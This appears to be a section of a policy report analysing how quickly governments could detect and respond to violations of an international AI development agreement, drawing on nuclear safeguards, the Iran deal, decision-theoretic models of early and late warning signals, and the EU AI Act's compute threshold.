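A response has five steps. Someone has to detect a suspicious sign, and inspectors or analysts have to confirm that it isn't innocent. Governments then have to decide together what to do and act, for example by blocking a chip shipment or ordering a training run to pause. Finally, the action has to take effect, which can take months in the case of sanctions. Once someone has detected the sign, the warning is useful if

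*time until the capability exists > time to confirm + decide + act + take effect*

This condition is stricter than the response window defined earlier, which also counts the time between a capability appearing and irreversible harm. People who would wait for demonstrated capabilities rely on that extra time, but those who want early action doubt governments could use it.

### The deadlines of nuclear inspectors

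The IAEA has worked with similar deadlines for decades. Its inspectors try to detect any diversion of nuclear material from civilian use before a state could make a bomb from it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. "Conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts. The table takes both from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

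| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

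The goals determine how often inspectors visit, but inspectors can visit less often if the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, so a real violator would probably take longer.

These goals leave other governments very little time to respond. The 2001 edition sets detection time roughly equal to conversion time, so an inspector who took the full detection time would find the diversion just as the bomb parts were ready. For plutonium metal, the detection goal is at least three times the conversion time. Conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the bomb, so governments would have some extra time.

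Specialists have long disagreed about how fast detection needs to be. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that opinions differed on whether to put more effort into speed or into sensitivity. Many member states were becoming less interested in deterring cheats through early detection than in being assured that no nuclear material was missing. The IAEA plans for different levels of sensitivity, with a 90% chance of detecting a diversion in some checks and only 20% in others. It usually limits false alarms to 5% or less.

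For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and conversion time would be how long a given stock of chips would take to train one. An installed cluster is like plutonium metal because it could produce a forbidden model within days or weeks, while a building site is more like low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to convert. The significant quantity of plutonium stays fixed at eight kilograms, but the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so inspectors would have to keep revising their deadlines.

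### The year that negotiators wanted from Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, at two to three months before the deal and at 12 months or more afterwards. A year would give other governments time to confirm a violation and respond. The text of the deal doesn't mention a year, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) points out, but the figure followed from its limits on enrichment capacity and on the uranium stockpile. The estimate covered only Iran's declared plants, so it did not account for a secret one.

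An AI agreement could not easily secure a year of breakout time in the same way. Under the earlier assumptions, a state would need a full year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP only if it had about 8,000 H100s or fewer. Colossus 2 alone has more than a hundred times that capacity. Unless governments give up nearly all their AI chips, a long breakout time has to depend on inspectors being able to prevent large clusters from doing forbidden work.

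*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take three days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single study for its claim that governments could detect a facility of that size.

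Iran's breakout time fell below a year after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American officials put it at as little as one week in March 2022 and at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Returning to the deal's limits would no longer have restored a full year. In June 2025, after the IAEA had declared Iran in violation of its obligations, the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*

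For more than three years, Iran's breakout time was too short for other governments to respond jointly, yet as far as outsiders know, Iran did not build a bomb. A short breakout time means that a response would come too late if a state decided to break out, but it is a poor predictor of whether the state will do so.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators paid too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes and updates.

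Iklé doubted that most consequences would be severe enough to deter violations. World opinion against a violator fades quickly. Sanctions worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may not want to endanger other policies that matter more to it. It could rebuild the forces it had given up under the agreement, but this "restorative" response might leave the violator no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected punitive measures that went further to deter better, but they would also require the injured country to spend more on defense and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

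In an AI pause, the restorative response is to resume development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that this can be enough to deter cheating if both countries would rather pause than race. In an example with invented values, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. If *p* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

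*p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*

so *p* has to be at least 32%. A cheat who gets caught ends up in a race, and so does much worse than by complying.

But the threat to race has to be credible. When Gan raised the example's mild risks to an 80% chance that a race would end in catastrophe, the country being cheated preferred to stay paused even after it found out. Its threat became credible only after about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. This is a problem for agreements because the governments most afraid of AI are the most likely to sign and the least likely to carry out such a threat. They would need a punishment that didn't require racing.

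Governments responding to a violation would also need allies. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Some governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator. A forbidden training run threatens every country if the fear is that AI will escape human control, but many countries might stay out of the dispute if the fear is that China or the United States will gain a military advantage.

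A violator can take advantage of such delays. A commentary on deterrence from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how states create "irrevocable facts on the ground" while others are still looking for proof. A trained model could be one of those facts. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but does not specify a response. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would save time when they have to decide.

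### What is left at each stage of an AI project

Suppose a state builds a data center for 100,000 H100s and uses it to train a forbidden model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that other governments notice each sign immediately and then need 120 days to respond. They take 60 days to confirm the violation, about as long as inspectors in Iraq needed to judge the aluminum tubes. They take another 30 days to decide what to do, and 30 more to act and for the action to take effect. The two 30-day figures are guesses and probably optimistic.

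| First sign | Days until the model exists | After a 120-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Workers clear the land | about 640 | about 520 days to spare |
| The roof is finished | about 180 | about 60 days to spare |
| The developer gives 60 days' notice of the run | 89 | 31 days late |
| The run starts | 29 | 91 days late |
| The run starts on 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 2 | 118 days late |
| A test of the finished model shows the capability | 0 | 120 days late |

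The first row uses the 20 months that Horinger took to get its first building working. If governments took six months to notice that site, they would still have about 11 months to spare. But the first two rows apply only when the violator needs a new building.

A faster response would make the later signs more useful. If inspectors were already in the data center, they might confirm a violation in ten days, a small council might decide in five, and the operator could stop the chips within a day. That would leave nearly two weeks of a 29-day run. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a council of only the United States and China and limiting the number of parties needed to change the agreement, partly so that it could adapt quickly.

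Governments can also delegate the decision. Article IV of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, would let the monitoring agency order a pause in a training run if it saw worrying capabilities, without first consulting the member states. Even this would probably be too slow for a two-day run without scheduled pauses for testing.

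The response may depend on hardware. Some proposals would build an agreement's rules into the chips, so that the chips block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state might secretly prepare a way around these restrictions before it defects. The other side, unprepared, could then need longer to unlock its own chips, and the defector would build a lead in the meantime.

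### A deadline that moves during a pause

If the main fear is that a rival will get ahead, the deadline is the moment when a cheating rival would catch up. Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind, and asks how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. The follower improves through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the speed of its own research is constant, it catches up after

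*(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months*

Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, a six-month lead therefore gives the leader 12 months.

The 12 months shrink as the pause goes on. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need only 8.6 months if it began cheating a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

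In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Each month that governments need to act after detection shortens this period by about four months, to 14.8 months with a one-month delay and 10.9 with a two-month delay. More evenly matched countries have less time to begin with. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

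These numbers come from an invented scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The way the window shrinks is more convincing than the dates, and it is another reason to count chips. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, compute growth would no longer shorten the window.

In the model, it also takes less monitoring to deter cheating than to stop it. A 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example.

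### Why a finished model is hard to take back

Bombs can destroy centrifuges or a data center, but not copies of a model stored elsewhere. Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments should therefore prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained. Deleting the model afterwards would not be enough, because a state could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training creates many copies because developers spread the work over many chips and save checkpoints. Even secure logs might not be sufficient proof, because someone with access to the machines could try to extract the weights from physical traces of the computation, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

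Barnett's other reason is that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. Even the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents might be too high, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just about enough to hold one of the leading open models. Inspectors could monitor the developer from then on, but someone might already have taken a copy of its model.

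Barnett considers the development of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful one, so the point of no return might come before any model could cause a disaster directly. Nobody knows how to recognize that point in advance. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

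### Reasons to think late action can still work

Barnett's argument is strongest if dangerous capabilities appear suddenly. If they grow gradually, weaker models give some warning of stronger ones. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, measured by how long the tasks take people. Suppose a dangerous capability requires completing 40-hour tasks and the best current model can complete 10-hour ones. At that pace, models would reach it in two doublings, or about 14 months. Testing today's model would then give more warning than seeing a finished roof. This works only for models that governments are allowed to test, and only if danger depends this simply on task length.

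Harm can also take time after the capability exists. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it. The 2025 paper on hardware guarantees similarly argues that if governments could verify compliance almost immediately, cheating to gain a decisive advantage would be worthwhile only if the cheater could gain it within perhaps a few hours. Few military advantages come that quickly. Harms that need many copies of a model would still depend on large data centers, which other governments could cut off from new chips.

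Governments might also contain a model or defend against it. Barnett accepts that authorities might stop leaked weights from spreading if only a small group had them, though they could not easily verify that nobody had made more copies. IFP recommends spending more on defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, so that new capabilities do less damage. Such preparation gives governments more time to respond, and it does not depend on catching a violator.

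How much it helps depends on the harm. Software companies can often fix a security hole within days or weeks. Making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and one successful release of a pathogen might be enough to cause the harm. IFP acknowledges that in some fields people may be unable to develop defenses in time. For those fields, it is safer to plan with the stricter condition at the start of this section.

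### How AI-run research would change the window

The largest uncertainty is whether AI will soon do most AI research, and how much that would speed up progress. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing their own research could far exceed human capabilities within months or a few years.

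In Gan's scenario, without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Governments that noticed at the halfway point and needed 120 days to respond would finish about a month too late. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos would happen every week or even every day. No council could deliberate at that speed, so any useful response would have to be automatic or already in place.

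IFP also gives reasons why the window might stay longer. Full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, useful data could run short, and skills learned on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR estimated in November that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which supports the case for a short window, at least for one company and one kind of work.

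Governments control some of what determines the window. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds about a month and a half to the original 12 months, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds almost three. Better security at the leading laboratories might therefore add more time than tighter limits on the follower's chips. Faster growth in compute shortens the window. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date at which the pause was worthwhile would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9, the same loss as if the response took two months longer.

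## When a noisy early signal is worth more than a reliable late one

A government that sees a suspicious building site can act at once or wait for a test of the finished AI model. The better choice depends on how accurate each signal is, whether a response would still work after waiting, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A small mathematical model can combine these factors. Its numbers are made up, so it is mainly useful for showing how the better choice changes as the numbers change.

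Suppose a government watches one rival for a year. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is violating the agreement, *L* the loss if the violation succeeds, and *C* the cost of acting against a rival that has done nothing wrong. For each signal, *h* is the chance that it appears if there is a violation, *f* is the chance that it appears if there is none, and *e* is the chance that a response at that point works. The example sets *p* at 0.05 and uses these values:

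| | Early signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *h* | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate, *f* | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a response works, *e* | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On average, acting on a signal prevents a loss of *p × h × e × L* and wastes *(1 − p) × f × C* on false alarms. With 1 for the early signal and 2 for the late one, acting early is better if

*p × L × (h₁e₁ − h₂e₂) > (1 − p) × C × (f₁ − f₂)*

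*h₁e₁* is 0.72 and *h₂e₂* is 0.19. Acting early prevents 0.0265*L* more harm and costs 0.171*C* more in false alarms. It is therefore better when *L* is more than about 6.5 times *C*. If delaying an innocent company's data center costs $1 billion, the government should act early when a successful violation would cause more than about $6.5 billion in damage.

The late signal does badly in this example because it comes too late, and greater accuracy would hardly help. Even a perfect test, with no missed violations or false alarms, would only move the threshold from 6.5*C* to 7.3*C*. But if a late response worked more than about 76% of the time, the late signal would be better however large *L* was. Much of the disagreement between people who want early action and people who would wait is therefore about whether governments could still stop a violator that already has its model.

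The rule counts *C* only for false alarms, although acting against a real violator also has downsides. Including them changes the threshold only slightly, to 6.2*C*.

### Most early alarms are false

In 1,000 cases like this one, 50 would involve a violation, and the early signal would catch 40 of them. It would also appear in 190 of the 950 cases without a violation, so 190 of its 230 alarms, or about 83%, would be false. About 29% of the late signal's alarms would be false.

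The early signal is right about 80% of the time in both groups, but most of its alarms are false because innocent cases are so much more common than violations. If *p*, the base rate of violations, were 1%, about 96% of early alarms would be false, and if it were 20%, half would be.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated an ideal warning system that knew each earthquake's size and location immediately but could not predict exactly how hard the ground would shake at a given place. For a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as precautions, acting whenever the chance of damaging shaking reached 5% cut preventable losses by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts were false. Waiting until the chance was 50% cut them by only 28%, because most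 of the damaging earthquakes then came without an alert.

Ducking under a desk during an earthquake alert is almost no trouble, so people can do it often. Minson and colleagues contrast this with the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, which costs more than $250 million, and doubt that such alerts are a good reason for one. In an AI agreement, requesting an explanation is like ducking under a desk, but sanctions or an attack on a data center are more like the shutdown.

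Weather forecasters use a similar rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that precautions are worth taking if the probability of the event exceeds their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. If there is a 10% chance of rain, precautions are worthwhile when they cost less than a tenth of the damage they would prevent. In the example, the chance of a violation after one early alarm is about 17%, so a response that works 90% of the time is worthwhile if it costs less than about 16% of *L*.

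A signal also has to be better than no signal. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), a paper on predicting financial crises, compares each model with a policymaker who always sounds the alarm and one who never does. In the AI example, acting on the early signal is better than never acting once *L* exceeds 5.3*C*. If *L* exceeds about 84*C*, the government would do better to act against every rival without waiting for a signal, because the 20% of violations that the signal misses would do more harm than the extra false alarms. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) finds that a forecast is most valuable to users whose ratio of cost to loss is close to the base rate. With *p* at 5%, the signal is therefore most valuable to a government whose *L* is about 20*C*.

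### Inspecting before acting

The government's third option is to send inspectors when the early signal appears and act only if they find a violation. Suppose an inspection costs 0.05*C*, detects 90% of violations and falsely reports a violation in 5% of cases where there is none. Suppose also that the delay lowers the chance that a response works from 0.9 to 0.8.

The two accuracy figures resemble the IAEA's goals for some of its nuclear checks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) also uses the 90% figure to model the detection of secret nuclear programs. This assumption is generous because hidden sites are harder to check than declared material.

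The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Loss prevented | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the early signal | 0.036*L* | 0.19*C* |
| Inspect after the early signal | 0.0288*L* | 0.021*C* |
| Act on the late signal | 0.0095*L* | 0.019*C* |

Inspection prevents 80% as much harm as acting immediately, for about a ninth of the cost. Slightly more than half of that cost comes from the inspections and the rest from acting on wrong accusations. Inspection is better than doing nothing once *L* exceeds about 0.7*C*, and better than acting immediately until *L* reaches about 23*C*. Between those two values, it is also better than waiting for the late signal.

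Inspection works well because it removes most of the false alarms. If inspectors report a violation, the chance that there is one rises from 17% to 79%, so about a fifth of the accusations would still be wrong. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, which is lower than before the alarm, so an innocent rival has a reason to let the inspectors in.

The upper limit of 23*C* comes from the violations that succeed under inspection, either because the response starts later or because the inspectors miss them. Once *L* is large enough, these violations do more harm than the false alarms that inspection avoids.

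If inspectors can visit every year without waiting for a signal, then on the same assumptions, routine inspections would prevent exactly as much harm as acting immediately on every early alarm, at about half the cost. They would also be better than inspecting only after an alarm if *L* exceeded about 11*C*. So the case for acting on an early alarm without checking it is strongest where inspectors have no regular access.

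### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column compares inspecting after an early signal with acting on the early signal, acting on the late signal, and doing nothing.

| Change | Early signal beats late once *L* exceeds | Inspection is best when *L* is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5*C* | 0.7*C* and 23*C* |
| Violations are rarer (*p* = 0.01) | 34*C* | 3.5*C* and 123*C* |
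| Violations are more common (*p* = 0.2) | 1.4*C* | 0.2*C* and 4.7*C* |
| Early false-alarm rate is 0.4 | 14*C* | 1.4*C* and 47*C* |
| Early detection rate is 0.5 | 13*C* | 1.1*C* and 38*C* |
| Late response works 60% of the time | 23*C* | 6.7*C* and 23*C* |
| Late response works 80% of the time | Never | Never |
| Response after inspection works 50% of the time | 6.5*C* | 1.2*C* and 9.4*C* |

The base rate, *p*, affects the thresholds most. Two governments that agreed about everything else would act very differently if one put *p* at 1% and the other at 20%. If a late response is likely enough to work, there is no case for acting early.

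If the early signal catches fewer than about 21% of violations, the late signal is better at any *L*, because acting early on so few cases prevents less harm than acting late on nearly all of them. Inspecting at the 20% detection rate that the IAEA accepts in some checks would therefore be worse than waiting for the late signal.

### Waiting for another sign

So far each signal has appeared once or not at all. In practice, analysts receive a steady stream of satellite images, customs records and reports, and after each one they can raise the alarm or wait for the next. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. They assume that something changes at an unknown time and look for the rule that detects the change soonest without exceeding a chosen rate of false alarms.

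CUSUM, a standard rule for detecting a change, keeps a running total. An observation adds to the total if it is more likely after the change than before it, and subtracts if it is less likely, but the total never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data that shift after observation 500, too slightly to notice by eye. With a threshold of 2, the rule detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

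No rule can avoid this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

*delay in observations = ln(1/α) ÷ D*

where *α* is the number of false alarms per observation and *D* measures how much evidence an average observation provides once the change has happened. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same number of observations to the delay. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, cutting the chance of a false alarm from about 0.56% to 0.056% lengthened the average delay from 13.9 observations to 18.6.

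For a sign with the early signal's rates of 0.8 and 0.2, *D* is about 0.83. If analysts could check one such sign each month, cutting false alarms tenfold would take nearly three more months. There is enough time for that if construction takes 20 months and analysts notice it early, but not if the first sign is a training run that lasts two days. Weaker signs have a smaller *D*, so the same reduction would take longer.

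Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a version that starts from a prior probability, updates it after each observation and sounds the alarm when the probability passes a threshold. The update is simplest with odds. A 5% chance of a violation is odds of 1 to 19. Each early sign is four times as likely if there is a violation as if there is none, so it multiplies the odds by four. One sign raises the probability to 17%, a second to 46% and a third to 77%. If analysts look for a sign and don't find it, the odds fall by the same factor, which cancels the effect of one earlier sign.

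This works only if the signs are independent. Analysts who estimate both a site's power and its chips from the same photograph of cooling fans will be too confident if they count the estimates as two signs. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats dependent sources as one source. When a source reports again, the paper's method also revises the weight given to that source's earlier reports. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods can cover one another's weaknesses, which is most likely when the methods fail for different reasons. Energy monitoring and heat images, however, might both miss a data center inside a power plant.

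Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. After November 26, 1941, American listeners picked up no radio signals that they attributed to the Japanese carriers. Some intelligence reports noted only that there was no indication of the fleet moving. In their model, this silence counts as evidence, because a fleet approaching Hawaii would be more likely to stay silent than one elsewhere. Similarly, if a laboratory that normally publishes its chip purchases suddenly stopped publishing them, that might be a sign too.

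The analyst in their model decides in each period whether to alert the leadership or wait, taking into account how much time a response needs. An alert that comes too late for the response counts as missed. But the model assumes that the crisis will eventually happen, so an alert can be premature but never completely false. That assumption would be wrong for an AI agreement in which most parties never cheat, and it would make early alerts look better than they are.

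*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. Suppose one early sign has appeared and waiting another month would reduce the chance that a response works from 0.9 to 0.8. With a 17% chance of a violation, the expected cost of delay is about 0.017*L*. If *L* is ten times *C*, this equals 0.17*C*, and waiting is worthwhile only if the new evidence is likely to save more than that.

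### What the model leaves out

The model treats the detection rate as fixed, but violators can choose projects that are hard to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that satellites might miss data centers below about 10 megawatts. If they do, a state could split its chips among smaller sites, each with fewer potential informants on staff. The early detection rate could then fall from 80% to below 21%, the level at which early action stops being worthwhile, while large innocent sites would still cause false alarms.

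Late signals can degrade too, because gaps in testing can hide a dangerous capability, as the model by Bova and colleagues showed. If such gaps cut the late signal's detection rate from 95% to 60%, the threshold for early action would fall only from 6.5*C* to 5.7*C*, again because a late response seldom works in the example.

The chance of a violation, *p*, also depends on the policy. Better detection may reduce *p* by deterring a rival. Punishing innocent rivals may raise it, since a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply.

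The model also covers only one year, and false alarms accumulate. If the chance of a false early alarm were an independent 20% each year, a state that complied for ten years would have an 89% chance of at least one. Inspecting before acting would reduce its chance of being wrongly accused over the decade to about 10%. Past cases suggest that leaders act more slowly on a warning after a false alarm. If allies became so reluctant that an early response worked only half the time, the early signal would be better than the late one only if *L* exceeded 16*C*.

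The model treats the two signals as alternatives, but a government could use both, inspecting after early alarms and still acting if the late signal appeared. If the two signals' errors were independent, adding the late signal would be worthwhile once *L* exceeded about 7*C*. Below that, the harm from its extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of the few late successes.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows *p* or *L* well. There is no record of AI treaty violations from which to estimate *p*, and estimates of *L* range from a lost commercial advantage to human extinction.

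### Precaution and its critics

One response to this ignorance is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. For an AI agreement, the principle means that governments should act without waiting for proof that a rival's data center will produce a dangerous model.

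The arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose one adviser puts *p* at 1% and another at 20%, and a government trusts them equally. Their separate thresholds for preferring the early signal are 34*C* and 1.4*C*. The model uses the average *p*, 10.5%, which gives a threshold of only 2.9*C*. The more worried adviser influences the result much more because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that this adviser is right.

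Uncertainty about *L* can further strengthen the case for acting early. Some decision theorists recommend choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available. If *L* is known only to lie between 1 and 40 times *C*, inspecting after an early alarm has the smallest worst-case regret of the three policies. If *L* might be as much as 100*C*, acting immediately has the smallest, even if the government thinks so high a figure is unlikely.

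That is also the weakness of the argument. Whoever chooses the worst case to assume determines the policy, and it is easy to imagine a worse one. If *L* were ten million times *C*, then under the model a government should act against every rival without any signal, even if the chance of a violation were one in a million. Hardly anyone would accept this, and a government that acted this way would soon have no agreement left to enforce.

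Critics also point out that acting on a warning can itself lead to disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. A strike on an innocent rival's data center could start a war, and milder restrictions could delay useful medicines. If the harm from a false alarm, *C*, were as much as a fifth of *L*, acting immediately on the early signal would be worse than waiting for the late one. A government therefore can't assume the worst about *L* and treat *C* as minor.

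Supporters of early preparation have similar doubts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes ways for the United States to prepare to slow the riskiest AI research, but acknowledges that the benefits might not outweigh the harms, especially if governments regulate badly. IFP suggests choosing near-term policies that focus on serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and bring some benefit even if the feared developments do not happen.

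The precautionary case is much stronger for inspections than for sanctions or attacks. In the example, inspecting is still better than acting immediately when *C* is a fifth of *L*, and its advantage grows as false alarms become more harmful. Inspection also suits a government that is unsure about *p*, because inspectors can find out whether this rival is cheating without first settling how common cheating is. But these advantages depend on the rival letting the inspectors in while there is still time to act on what they find.

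## Tying stronger responses to stronger evidence

An agreement can use both early and late signals by matching each response to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious building site is weak evidence, so it leads to a question and perhaps an inspection. Evidence about a particular training run leads to a pause. Only a demonstrated capability, or proof of deliberate cheating, leads to lasting restrictions or penalties. This is an if-then commitment with several conditions. The main argument for the milder responses is the calculation that favored inspecting before acting.

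The ladder below is one example. The deadlines for answering questions and granting access come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The four-day deadline for a vote comes from the nuclear test-ban treaty. The other deadlines are assumptions.

| Evidence | Response | Deadline | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared building site, or chips missing from the declarations | Ask for an explanation | 5 days to answer | Yes, at almost no cost |
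| No answer, or one that doesn't fit the evidence | Inspect the site | 4 days to vote, then access within 24 hours | Mostly, but inspectors can't unlearn secrets |
| An undeclared run, records that don't match, or a worrying test of a checkpoint | Pause the run | Immediately, for 30 days unless renewed | Yes, but the developer loses time |
| A forbidden capability in a finished model, or proof of deliberate cheating | Secure the weights, restrict chips, impose sanctions | 14 days to decide, review every 6 months | Only partly, and at great cost |

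The responses become harder to undo as the evidence improves. A developer can resume from a saved checkpoint after a mistaken pause, though a 30-day pause would roughly double the length of a 29-day run. A company that loses its customers to sanctions may never get them back.

If an inspection lasts ten days, the first two steps take 20 days. That is fast enough if the first sign is a finished roof, about 180 days before the model exists. But it leaves only nine days of a 29-day run, and it is far too slow for a two-day run. Governments must therefore be able to start at whichever step the evidence supports. If inspectors find an undeclared run in progress, they should pause it before investigating further.

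### A presumption that developers can rebut

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold in this way. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Such a model counts as a systemic risk. Its developer may still sell it, but must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

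The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer can ask it to reconsider such a decision after six months, but only with new reasons.

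This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because crossing the threshold only shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The timing is less helpful, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about three days on 100,000 H100s and a notice sent two weeks after crossing the threshold could arrive after the model is finished. Developers usually know a run's size in advance, which should start the two-week period earlier, but they don't have to wait for the Commission's reply before training.

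Stronger responses became available on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff as enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

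*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to move on to stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Graduated responses are of little use if the authorities lack the staff or the will to go past the first step.

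The threshold appears not to have changed in 2026. In 2025 France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the Act that July, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the main reasons as late technical standards and unexpectedly heavy compliance costs, and there has been no clear sign of a new threshold since.

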